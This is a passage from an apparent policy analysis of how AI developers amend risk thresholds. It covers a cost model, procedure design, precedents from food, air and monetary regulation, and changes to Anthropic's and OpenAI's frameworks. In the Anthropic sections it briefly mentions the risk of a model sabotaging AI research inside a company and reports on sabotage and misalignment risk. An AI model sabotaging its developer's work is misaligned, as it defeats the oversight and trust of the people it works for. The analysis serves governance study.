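The fixed rule costs 20, so amendment is better if k is below 10. For this developer, the easiest procedure is the best one.

The developer that bears only 20 percent of the harm gains 2, as before, if it drops the safeguards after a warning. If it drops them after an all-clear, it gains 18, because it saves 20 and bears only 2 of the expected harm of 10. If amending is free, it will amend every time, and the expected cost to society is 50.

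One remedy is a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer allows every amendment that follows an all-clear and blocks one that follows a warning with probability r. Society's cost is then:

> Expected cost = 5 + 0.5 × (20r + 90 × (1 − r)) = 50 − 35r

This is below 20 only if r is above 6/7, or about 0.86. So even with a reviewer who stops four out of five unjustified changes, society would be better off with no amendments at all.

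The other remedy is to make amending the threshold burdensome. The developer gains 18 from a justified change and only 2 from an unjustified one, so any burden between 2 and 18 will deter unjustified changes but not justified ones.

| Cost of amending (k) | When the developer amends | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 50 |
| 1 | Always | 51 |
| 3 | Only after an all-clear | 16.5 |
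| 8 | Only after an all-clear | 19 |
| 14 | Only after an all-clear | 22 |
| Amendment forbidden | Never | 20 |

A costly exit is therefore better here than a free exit or no exit, provided it costs between 2 and 10. Above 10, the procedure costs more than the amendments save. If the developer instead paid a fee to the state, the money would still be available for other uses, so society's cost would be 15 for any fee between 2 and 18.

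If the harm is $1 billion, as in the earlier comparison with SB 53's penalties, a cost of 2 in the table represents $20 million. Writing a justification and posting it within 30 days costs almost nothing by comparison, so the current legal procedure is close to the table's top row.

Cost alone works less well on a developer that bears very little of the harm. With a share of 10 percent, the developer gains 11 from an unjustified change, so k would have to be above 11 to deter it, and the fixed rule would then cost society less. The break-even share is one ninth. Adding a reviewer, even a mediocre one, can make a moderate cost sufficient. Suppose the reviewer blocks only half of unjustified changes, but the developer bears k even when its change is blocked. The expected gain from trying falls from 11 to 5.5, so a k of 6 is enough to deter it. Society's cost is then 18, compared with 32.5 with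 the same reviewer and no k.

These figures assume that the reviewer never blocks a justified change and that everyone knows what the test found, neither of which will be quite true in practice.

### Deciding what counts as loosening

The example restricts only changes that remove safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results, described earlier, support the same asymmetry, so a drafter can make the threshold quicker to tighten than to loosen.

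Some changes do both. Suppose the developer replaces the doubling clause in the first section with "at least ten more successes per hundred attempts". The model that raises the success rate from 40 to 70 percent then needs safeguards, but the one that raises it from 1 to 2 percent no longer does. The developer would no doubt call this change a correction, and would probably be right.

A workable rule is to treat a change as loosening if any model would need fewer safeguards under the new text than under the old. During the notice period, the developer can apply both versions and use the safeguards that either one requires. Any stricter requirements then take effect immediately, while outsiders have time to examine any reduction in safeguards before it does.

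If a threshold is much harder to loosen than to tighten, a developer may hesitate to tighten it. The drafter can let the developer adopt a stricter threshold provisionally, with the earlier one returning after six months unless the developer confirms the change. This lets a safety team act on a worrying but uncertain result without committing the company permanently.

### Choosing who proposes and approves

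Many people should be able to propose a change, because the person who notices that a threshold is wrong may be a junior researcher or an outside tester. Neither is on OpenAI's list of people who can propose changes. A developer can protect senior staff from too many weak proposals without restricting who may submit them, by requiring an answer only to proposals that identify a specific fault.

Approval matters much more for loosening a threshold than for tightening one. It protects against decisions made under launch pressure, so the approver should not run the product or report to someone who does. OpenAI gives its legal department the central role. Lawyers may well restrain a careless executive, but they have a reason to prefer vague wording and are poorly qualified to judge whether a virology test was sound.

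An independent approver can still fail if the only evidence comes from the people who want the change. METR would give its audit function access to interviews, meetings and outside auditors, which should help. Approval can also be too slow. METR's board-level committee has to meet only once a quarter, so an urgent tightening might wait three months unless the committee held an extra meeting. The head of safety should therefore be able to tighten a threshold alone and tell the board afterwards.

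### Setting the evidence for a change

A drafter can require the developer to justify any amendment by citing something it didn't know when it set the threshold. This stops the developer from loosening the threshold just because a model is about to cross it. The rule should also allow amendments that correct errors of reasoning, such as the arithmetic problem in the doubling clause, which a developer can find without a new laboratory trial.

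Developers can get around an evidence rule by choosing which test results to report. A dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test that catches 90 percent of such models. If a developer runs five of these tests with independent errors and reports only the best result, that chance rises to about 41 percent. Developers should therefore have to disclose every relevant test they ran, including the ones they abandoned.

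Too high a standard of evidence can make a threshold permanent in practice. This would happen if a framework allowed loosening only after a laboratory trial had ruled out a doubling, which could take more than a thousand people per group. The drafter should check that somebody could produce the evidence the clause requires before the models are obsolete.

Requiring a second test by an outside evaluator is often a sensible compromise, because it makes amending more expensive and also provides information. In the worked example, suppose the developer can drop safeguards only if two 90 percent tests with independent errors both give an all-clear. For a developer acting in society's interest, the expected cost falls from 15 to 12.3, plus half the price of the second test, since the developer orders it only after a first all-clear. The second test is worth buying if it costs less than 5.4. A second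 test with the same blind spot as the first adds much less, so the evaluator should use a different method.

### Giving notice and fixing the effective date

Advance notice lets outsiders object before a change matters. It also makes suspicious timing easier to see, especially if the developer has published a forecast. Developers that sign the EU Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. If a developer forecasts that it will reach the next tier in the autumn, and in August proposes raising the threshold for that tier, outsiders can ask whether it is trying to avoid crossing the threshold.

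Sixty days' notice alone is not much of a deterrent. If the developer can release the model with safeguards in the meantime, it loses only two months of the savings from dropping them, so dropping them is still worthwhile. Notice mainly helps if someone can use the time to block the change, or at least to embarrass the developer. The notice therefore needs to include the test results, because a new number alone gives experts little to examine.

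Advance notice can also be dangerous. If a developer finds that its threshold misses a serious attack, it shouldn't publish the details and then wait two months to act. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter propose updating the Code itself through regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and through emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. A framework can do the same on a shorter schedule, with emergency updates allowed only to tighten a threshold.

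Even a stricter threshold may need a short delay for models already in use. If it applied to them at once, a developer might be in breach before its engineers could install the safeguards, and so would have a legal reason to put off announcing the change. The stricter threshold should apply immediately to new releases and from a fixed date, perhaps 30 days later, to existing models. If the danger is grave enough, the developer should withdraw the existing model during that time.

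### Protecting an assessment that has already begun

The simplest way for a developer to avoid an inconvenient test result is to loosen the threshold after seeing it. A drafter can prevent this by keeping the old threshold for any model the developer has begun to test, unless the new one is stricter, in which case it applies at once.

The developer may respond by renaming the model, so the clause should also cover modified versions. Because developers keep building on earlier models, it has to specify how much modification makes a version a new model. SB 53 already requires frameworks to say when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need new disclosures. A drafter could use that definition here, so that a version counts as a new model if it meets the definition and otherwise keeps the old threshold. The developer would then have some reason not to stretch the definition in either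 direction, since calling a version new also means publishing a new report.

If the old threshold really is wrong, this protection may force the developer to keep unnecessary safeguards on one more model. In the worked example, keeping them wastes 20, while dropping safeguards after a warning has an expected harm of 90. An exception for obvious errors would reduce the waste, but the same independent approver should have to grant it, and the developer should publish the old result alongside the new one.

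### Letting the threshold expire

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate", so a developer can complete the review and still keep an obsolete threshold. An expiry date forces the developer to decide whether to renew the threshold, because it lapses otherwise.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what applies after the threshold lapses. If no threshold applies, the developer can escape its obligation by doing nothing. If stronger safeguards apply to every new model until the developer renews the threshold, it has a good reason to finish the work on time. New York's RAISE Act applies expiry to disclosure statements rather than thresholds. Large developers must renew a statement covering matters such as ownership and contact details at least every two years, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without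 a current one. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, a very small sum for a large developer.

Two years would be too long a term for a capability threshold. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about two and a half times in six months and almost sixfold in a year. A six-month term therefore suits a cyberattack threshold better than an annual one, while a biological threshold based on slow laboratory trials might reasonably last a year.

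When terms are short, a busy committee may renew the same text every six months without reading it. The developer may also let a threshold expire and write a looser one, then claim that it has adopted a new threshold rather than amended the old one. The drafter can close this loophole by requiring any looser replacement to go through the full procedure for loosening a threshold.

### A sample procedure

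The following clause could accompany the doubling threshold for biological weapons. The periods are illustrative.

> Our head of safety may tighten this threshold at any time. The change applies immediately to new releases and models under assessment, and after 30 days to models already in use. It lapses after six months unless we confirm it. We will loosen this threshold only if an outside evaluator has tested the reasons for the change and our board's safety committee has approved it in writing. We will publish the proposal, our reasons and all relevant test results at least 60 days before the change takes effect, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It will not apply to any model we have begun to test. A change counts as loosening if any model would need fewer safeguards under the new text, even if others would need more. For such mixed changes, we will apply both the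 old and new texts until the notice period ends. This threshold expires 12 months after publication. If we have not renewed it by then, stronger safeguards will apply to every new model until we do. We will change these rules only by following the rules for loosening.

The state could check most of this from dates, signatures and published documents. The evaluator's independence is harder to check, because the developer would presumably choose and pay the evaluator. A state agency or an industry body could keep a list of evaluators and assign one.

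Without the last paragraph of the clause, a developer could delete the notice period one day and loosen the threshold the next. A developer might still try this and argue that SB 53 lets it modify any part of its framework as long as it publishes the change within 30 days. The state would reply that the 30-day rule is a minimum, and that the developer broke the framework in force when it made the change. The state has the better argument, since the developer must comply with the framework it wrote, including the part on updates. Even so, California's maximum penalty for a single violation is far below the $20 million the developer gains from an unjustified change in the $1 billion version of the example.

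## Fixed and revisable thresholds in food safety, air quality and monetary policy

Critics of early thresholds say they lock in errors. Capability thresholds are too new to test this claim, but three older cases give some evidence: a US ban on carcinogens in food, US air-quality limits, and the unemployment rates that two central banks used to guide interest rates. These thresholds took between six months and 38 years to replace.

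### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to prove that food additives were safe. Under a provision of the same law, now called the Delaney Clause, no additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could judge whether a test was sound and what it showed. But once the FDA found that an additive caused cancer, it had to refuse approval, however small the dose or large the benefit.

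Congress had a decent reason to set the limit at zero. Scientific witnesses had testified that nobody could determine a safe level for a carcinogen, as the federal appeals court ruling *Les v. Reilly* (9th Cir. 1992) recounts. In 1960 the health secretary defended the clause on the same ground, "unless and until cancer research makes a breakthrough", according to *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The secretary had named the evidence that should reopen the question, but the statute didn't mention it, and only Congress could act on it.

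Chemical detection improved first. In 1958 the smallest amount chemists could detect was 50 parts per million, according to the food-law scholar Richard Merrill. Later they could detect parts per trillion, and one part per trillion is 50 million times smaller. Packaging chemicals likely to get into food also counted as additives, so better instruments brought more of them under the Delaney Clause, which banned additives found to cause cancer. Cancer tests then improved too. Congress had expected to remove a few bad additives with little difficulty, but by 1981 researchers had linked more and more substances to cancer, including some useful ones.

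A related clause let farmers give cattle a carcinogenic drug if no residue would be found in the meat. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* pointed out that every method of detecting residues has a limit. "No residue" therefore meant none that the current method could find, and the limit fell whenever the method improved. A capability threshold that applies when a model "can" do something moves in the same way, because assessors find more abilities when they use better tools or let the model run for longer.

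Scientists could detect traces long before they could tell how dangerous the traces were. GAO cites a National Academy of Sciences report that applied ten mathematical models to the same rat data on saccharin, a sweetener. The models' estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000 cases of bladder cancer if every American drank one diet soft drink a day for life. With estimates that far apart, it is hard to say the zero limit was plainly wrong.

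Disagreement over what should replace the clause also made reform harder. Of the experts GAO interviewed, who were not a representative sample, 40 wanted to amend the clause and 10 wanted to keep it. The 40 included all 20 industry representatives, and the 10 included all six from consumer groups. Thirteen experts thought the FDA should weigh risks against benefits, another 13 preferred setting an acceptable level of risk, and four would have compared the health risks of using and not using each additive. One researcher feared that flexibility would draw the FDA into every scientific, political, social and economic battle.

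#### Pesticides and Les v. Reilly

Pesticide residues in processed food counted as additives, and so fell under the clause, if processing concentrated them above the level allowed on the raw crop. For residues on raw crops, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. A carcinogen allowed on tomatoes could therefore be illegal in ketchup. The Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that the clause affected only about 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides, though the group is an advocacy organization that defended the clause.

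In 1988 EPA tried to fix the problem without Congress by permitting residues whose lifetime cancer risk was below one in a million. The following May, the state of California, environmental groups and others asked EPA to revoke its approvals for several pesticides. EPA agreed that the pesticides caused cancer in animals but kept most of the approvals. The Ninth Circuit ruled in July 1992 that the clause allowed no exception for tiny risks. EPA was in effect asking the court to approve a system it thought more enlightened, but the court held that any change was "for Congress to direct".

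According to EPA's *Benomyl, Trifluralin, Mancozeb, and Phosmet; Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 1993, EPA ordered the revocations that July, and the manufacturers then asked for a delay. They also tried to reopen the finding that their products caused cancer, but EPA answered that they should have objected in 1990. The revocations took effect on June 30, 1994, just over five years after the petition, even though the text of the law was very clear and EPA had already made the factual finding.

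Strict enforcement made the clause more disruptive. Under another EPA policy, described by GAO, a pesticide that could not be approved for a processed food also lost its approval for the raw crop. The House Committee on Commerce's *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (1996) reports that the revocations EPA was considering could affect an estimated 100 crops. The committee approved a replacement for the clause by 45 votes to 0 in July 1996, and it became law the next month. Growers, chemical suppliers, and environmental and consumer groups all supported it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* (1998).

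The new law replaced the zero limit for pesticide residues with a general standard, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposures combined. The committee's bill surrounded those words with more exact rules:

- EPA had to review every existing limit within ten years, and a third of them within three.
- EPA could not set a limit below the level that its chosen method could detect, so better instruments alone could no longer tighten the law.
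- For many risks to children, EPA had to add a tenfold safety margin unless reliable data showed that a different margin was safe.
- If a limit relied on estimated residue levels, someone had to supply confirming data after five years. Otherwise EPA had to change or revoke the limit within 180 days.

This case is good evidence that an early threshold can last too long. The clause governed pesticide residues for 38 years, including 15 after GAO advised Congress to reconsider it. It still governs other food additives. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* reports the FDA's complaint that the clause "precludes FDA from using its expertise". But its errors were mostly on the side of caution, and Congress could have planned for them in 1958 by letting an agency set safe levels once scientists knew how.

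AI developers can amend their own frameworks, so they are less likely to get stuck in this way than a legislature that writes a number into law. But AI changes faster than anything food laws regulate. Benomyl did not change between the petition and EPA's revocation of its approval, whereas an AI developer would have replaced its model many times during a five-year case.

### Air-quality standards and the five-year review

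In the Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, Congress set the goal of protecting public health and left EPA to choose the numerical limits. EPA had 120 days to issue the first standards, and it met that deadline by relying on the few health studies available. In 1977 Congress told EPA to review every standard by the end of 1980 and at least every five years after that.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA had finished only one of the six reviews, for ozone, by the 1980 deadline. EPA finished the reviews for nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide in 1985, more than four years late. At the time of the report, EPA expected to finish those for sulphur dioxide and particulates in 1989, about eight and a half years late.

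EPA's schedule allowed 28 months for the science and 32 for the decision, a total of five years if there were no delays. There were many. Contractors delivered unusable drafts, senior officials left, and the White House budget office took about ten months longer than planned over two proposals. EPA extended one 90-day comment period by 11 months because so many people had responded. It also repeatedly paused to consider new research. A draft review of the evidence on lead came out in 1983, but by the time the scientific advisers met again, there were new studies to add, and the advisers did not approve the additions until August 1986.

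The delays continued. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, counted 200 EPA rules issued since 1993 under three Clean Air Act programmes, including the air-quality reviews. It found that 196 were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years (*EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence, Climate Change Regulations*). The table below uses dates from *NAAQS* (2026), an April survey by the law firm Jenner & Block. The last column adds five years to the date of each review.

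| Pollutant | Current limit dates from | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Fine particulates | 2024 | 2024 | 2029 |

Five of the six reviews were therefore overdue. Three reviews since 1971 have kept the carbon monoxide limit, so it may be right. But nobody can be sure an old limit is still right if its review is ten years late.

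#### Outside scientists and the courts

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of independent scientists, examines EPA's summary and interpretation of the research, which makes it harder for officials to choose only the studies they like. This also takes time. The committee met five times over 43 months on nitrogen dioxide, although EPA's schedule allowed for three meetings in a much shorter period. In 2018 EPA announced plans to speed up its reviews and disbanded a scientific panel that had advised on a specific pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. A faster review may not be an improvement if fewer independent scientists take part in it.

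The deadlines are enforced mainly through the courts. Private groups can sue EPA for missing one, and a settlement, EPA's *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017), set dates for reviewing the nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide standards. EPA finished those reviews in 2018 and 2019. But as of April 2026 nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews. Jenner & Block explain that environmental groups fear what the current administration would decide, and a review deadline has little force when the groups that could sue would rather keep the existing standard.

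EPA can move faster, as it did with the limit for fine particulates. It kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020, then lowered it to 9 in February 2024, well before the next review was due. Several states and industry groups sued. After the change of administration, EPA stopped defending the new limit and asked the court to cancel it, arguing that it had not first completed a "thorough review", according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

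On June 26, 2026, the court upheld the limit (Environmental Law Reporter, *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). It held that EPA doesn't need such a review when it revises a standard outside the five-year cycle. EPA had tried to restore the weaker limit without the full public process for changing rules. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) describes its request as part of a broader effort to avoid that process.

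Even a valid new limit may have little immediate effect. The EPA had two years to decide which areas met the 2024 air quality limit, and by April 2026 it had not done so.

Air monitors can measure the concentration of a pollutant directly, so scientists mostly argue about how much harm it does. For AI, both the level of a capability and the harm it could cause are uncertain. A five-year review cycle would also be far too slow for AI. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 7,000-fold in that time.

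### The two unemployment thresholds

By late 2012 the US Federal Reserve had held interest rates near zero for four years, and it wanted businesses and households to believe that rates would stay low. On December 12, its rate-setting committee said it expected to keep them there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent (the latest figure was 7.7 percent), provided that forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5 percent and people's long-term expectations of inflation remained stable. The committee considered these thresholds consistent with its earlier guidance that rates would probably stay low at least until mid-2015.

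On August 7, 2013, the Bank of England made a similar promise with an unemployment threshold of 7 percent. The rate was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank didn't expect it to reach 7 percent until about 2016. Three conditions could cancel the promise, two about inflation and one about financial stability.

Unemployment fell much faster than either bank had forecast. The US rate was 6.7 percent in February 2014 and 6.3 percent in April, sixteen months after the Federal Reserve announced its threshold. British unemployment was 7.1 percent in the figures published in January 2014 and 6.9 percent in those published in April. The Bank had expected unemployment to take about three years to fall that far, but it took eight months.

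The unemployment figures were fairly reliable, but they had become a poor guide to the health of the economy. In the United States, some people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. In Britain, output per worker was growing more slowly than expected, so employers hired more people to produce the same amount.

Both banks replaced their thresholds just before unemployment reached them. The Bank of England did so on February 12, 2014, six months after adopting its threshold, and said it would look at spare capacity across the economy instead. The Federal Reserve followed on March 19, after fifteen months, and said it would consider a wide range of information on jobs, inflation and financial conditions. It had prepared people for the change the previous December by saying that rates would probably stay near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent.

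The misjudged numbers did little direct damage, because crossing a threshold only meant that the central bank would reconsider its rate. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015, when US unemployment was 5 percent. The Bank of England waited until November 2017, when UK unemployment was 4.3 percent.

Opinions differ on how much credibility the banks lost. Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of the Federal Reserve's committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the committee's commitment to raising inflation back to 2 percent. In June 2014 the British MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank of England to an unreliable boyfriend, though his complaint was about its changing hints on interest rates in general. In a March 2014 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Filardo and Hofmann found that such guidance had made near-term interest rate expectations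 less volatile, but the evidence on longer-term expectations was less consistent.

The central banks had a stronger case for dropping a threshold at the last moment than an AI developer would have. They had no duty to act at the threshold, and they kept rates low for longer than they had promised. Like AI developers, they had set their own thresholds, but they are public bodies with no product to launch. Separate statistical agencies published the unemployment figures every month, so anyone could see that the forecasts were proving wrong. An AI developer may have the crucial test result weeks before anyone else and may never publish it.

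### How long correction took

The table compares the thresholds that have a clear replacement date. The last column starts from the first official decision or statement listed there because people disagree about when each threshold became wrong, and about whether the particulate limit was wrong at all.

| Threshold | Who could change it | Evidence used | Time in force | Time from official signal to change |
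|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero limit for carcinogenic pesticide residues | Congress | Whatever Congress found persuasive | 38 years | 15 years after GAO's advice |
| Particulate limit of 12 micrograms | EPA, after public comment | Health research | About 11 years | Just over 3 years after EPA decided to keep it |
| Federal Reserve, 6.5 percent | Its rate-setting committee | Monthly data and forecasts | 15 months | 3 months after the December 2013 statement |
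| Bank of England, 7 percent | Its rate-setting committee | Monthly data and forecasts | 6 months | 3 months after it brought its forecast forward in November 2013 |

All four thresholds were precise, so precision alone can't explain why one lasted about 75 times as long as another. The amendment procedure probably explains much of the difference. A small committee can revise a threshold at a scheduled meeting, while a new statute needs both houses of Congress and the president. But the thresholds that were easiest to change also had the best data, and four examples are too few to separate the two effects. An AI developer with a quick amendment procedure but no good test could still leave a bad threshold in place for years.

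The quickest procedures also gave outsiders the least power. Environmental groups could force EPA in court to follow the Delaney Clause, but nobody could realistically have sued the Federal Reserve for dropping its 6.5 percent threshold.

Congress and EPA also set the food and air limits for others. A food company could not raise its own pesticide limit, so the main risk of a slow procedure was that a bad rule would stay in force. Most AI developers set their own thresholds, so a quick procedure is also risky because they could use it to loosen them.

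## Judging whether a change was justified: the record of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten parts of their frameworks around the time a new model might have triggered them. A company can make such a change to correct a mistake or to avoid an obligation, and outsiders rarely see the discussions behind it. But they can compare the old and new texts, check the dates and read the company's explanation.

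### Five questions about a change

1. Did the developer cite new evidence? A test result, an incident or a specific flaw in the old reasoning counts. A bare statement that the new wording is better does not, since any developer could make it.
2. Was the old threshold about to bind? A change made years before any model comes close is unlikely to be an escape.
3. Did the change loosen or tighten the threshold? Under the rule suggested earlier, it counts as loosening if any model would need fewer safeguards under the new text.
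4. Would the next model have met the old wording? If not, the change did not free that model from anything.
5. Did anyone outside the company review the change first? Outside testing of a model is useful, but it is not a review of the new wording.

The same questions apply to changes in safeguards. Weakening the safeguards required when a model reaches a threshold has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

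### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has published at least nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), five of them in 2026. The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), apparently the latest as of early December.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a duty to show that a model is far enough below each threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
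| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and the lower AI research threshold |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
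| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to show the text to anyone outside the company before then.

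Version 2.0 shows that a company can loosen a rule openly and for a plausible reason. Anthropic reported that during the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months because rushed testing had produced worse results. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the old policy called for, and version 2.0 dropped that figure. Anthropic disclosed these failures, and its methods could not reliably predict such a margin anyway, though a critic could say that it relaxed the targets it had missed.

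### Insiders and the ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. The security safeguards originally made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exception to all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore no longer had to guard against the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still had to guard against other employees.

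Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave two reasons. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the danger was mostly that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

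The first reason is weaker than it looks. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but no less harmful, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model that Anthropic could not take back. Anthropic also cited no new test or incident, and it could have made the same argument when it wrote version 2.0 seven months earlier.

On May 22, eight days after the change, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Under Version 2.2's default, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Uncertainty therefore led to stronger safeguards, as a drafter would want.

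It also meant that Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter security standard that month. Staff had been unsure whether it covered skilled insiders, and Karnofsky considered that goal unrealistic in the time available. Under the policy, a company that could not meet the standard had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it had to delete the model's weights.

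So Anthropic probably narrowed the standard because it could not meet the broader reading in time. The change could still be a reasonable correction of an unrealistic promise, but Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had kept the old standard, announced that it did not yet meet the part about insiders, and given a date by which it would.

### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would pause the training of comparable or stronger models if it could not secure a model that needed ASL-3 protection. It described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) removed this commitment.

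Anthropic's explanation was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore acting on a forecast about its competitors, and the policy cites no new evidence that a pause would be unnecessary or harmful.

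Two of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and an outsider would find it even harder to prove that a delay was required.

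Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0. They worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise, they argued, would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. An actual pause would have been a credible warning that the danger was serious, whereas a report concluding that the risk is unacceptable but the release is justified will attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

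But the old promise was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 had a broader exception, which applied if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Some people lost trust in Anthropic when they learned how conditional the promise was, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the misunderstanding.

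They eventually came to a more positive view. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the escape clause would have a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They say that whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

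This is a good argument against a promise that nobody would keep, but Anthropic had other choices. It could have kept a smaller promise, such as delaying public release for a fixed period while continuing its research. Williams and Freund also fault the company's reasoning, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

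### The AI research threshold

Version 3.0 also removed the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research. A model met this threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out that a model had met the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

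The change relieved Anthropic of few requirements, although the timing looks bad. Crossing the lower threshold required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. The main loss was the duty to show that the risk was acceptable, since a risk report does not have to reach that conclusion.

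Anthropic then rewrote the remaining threshold twice:

| Version | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. |
| 3.1 | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. |
| 3.4 | It could replace all those staff, or AI progress is twice as fast both as it would be without AI's help and as the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. |

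The second route also requires that automated research be a plausible cause of the doubling, which the last two rows leave out. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification, since readers could have taken the old wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. But the change also replaced a fixed historical pace, which outsiders could try to estimate, with the pace in an imagined world without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

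The July change made the second route harder to meet. Suppose progress on some index reached 10 points a year before AI contributed much, and would now have slowed to 5 without AI but stays at 10 with it. That is twice the speed without AI, so it meets the April test for speed. To meet the July test, progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

Anthropic gave an unusually specific reason. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue at the same pace, but the company wants the threshold to catch progress that feeds on itself. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The argument makes sense, but a company in the example would already owe half of its progress to AI. Anthropic also uses the threshold to define "highly capable" models, so raising it postpones the two commitments to delay and the outside review that Anthropic must arrange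 when it heavily redacts a report on such a model.

In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. Techkoll doesn't identify the part. If it was the AI research threshold, Anthropic declared that it had reached a threshold it had loosened four months earlier, so evasion would be a less likely explanation for the July change.

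### The novel-weapons threshold and Mythos 5

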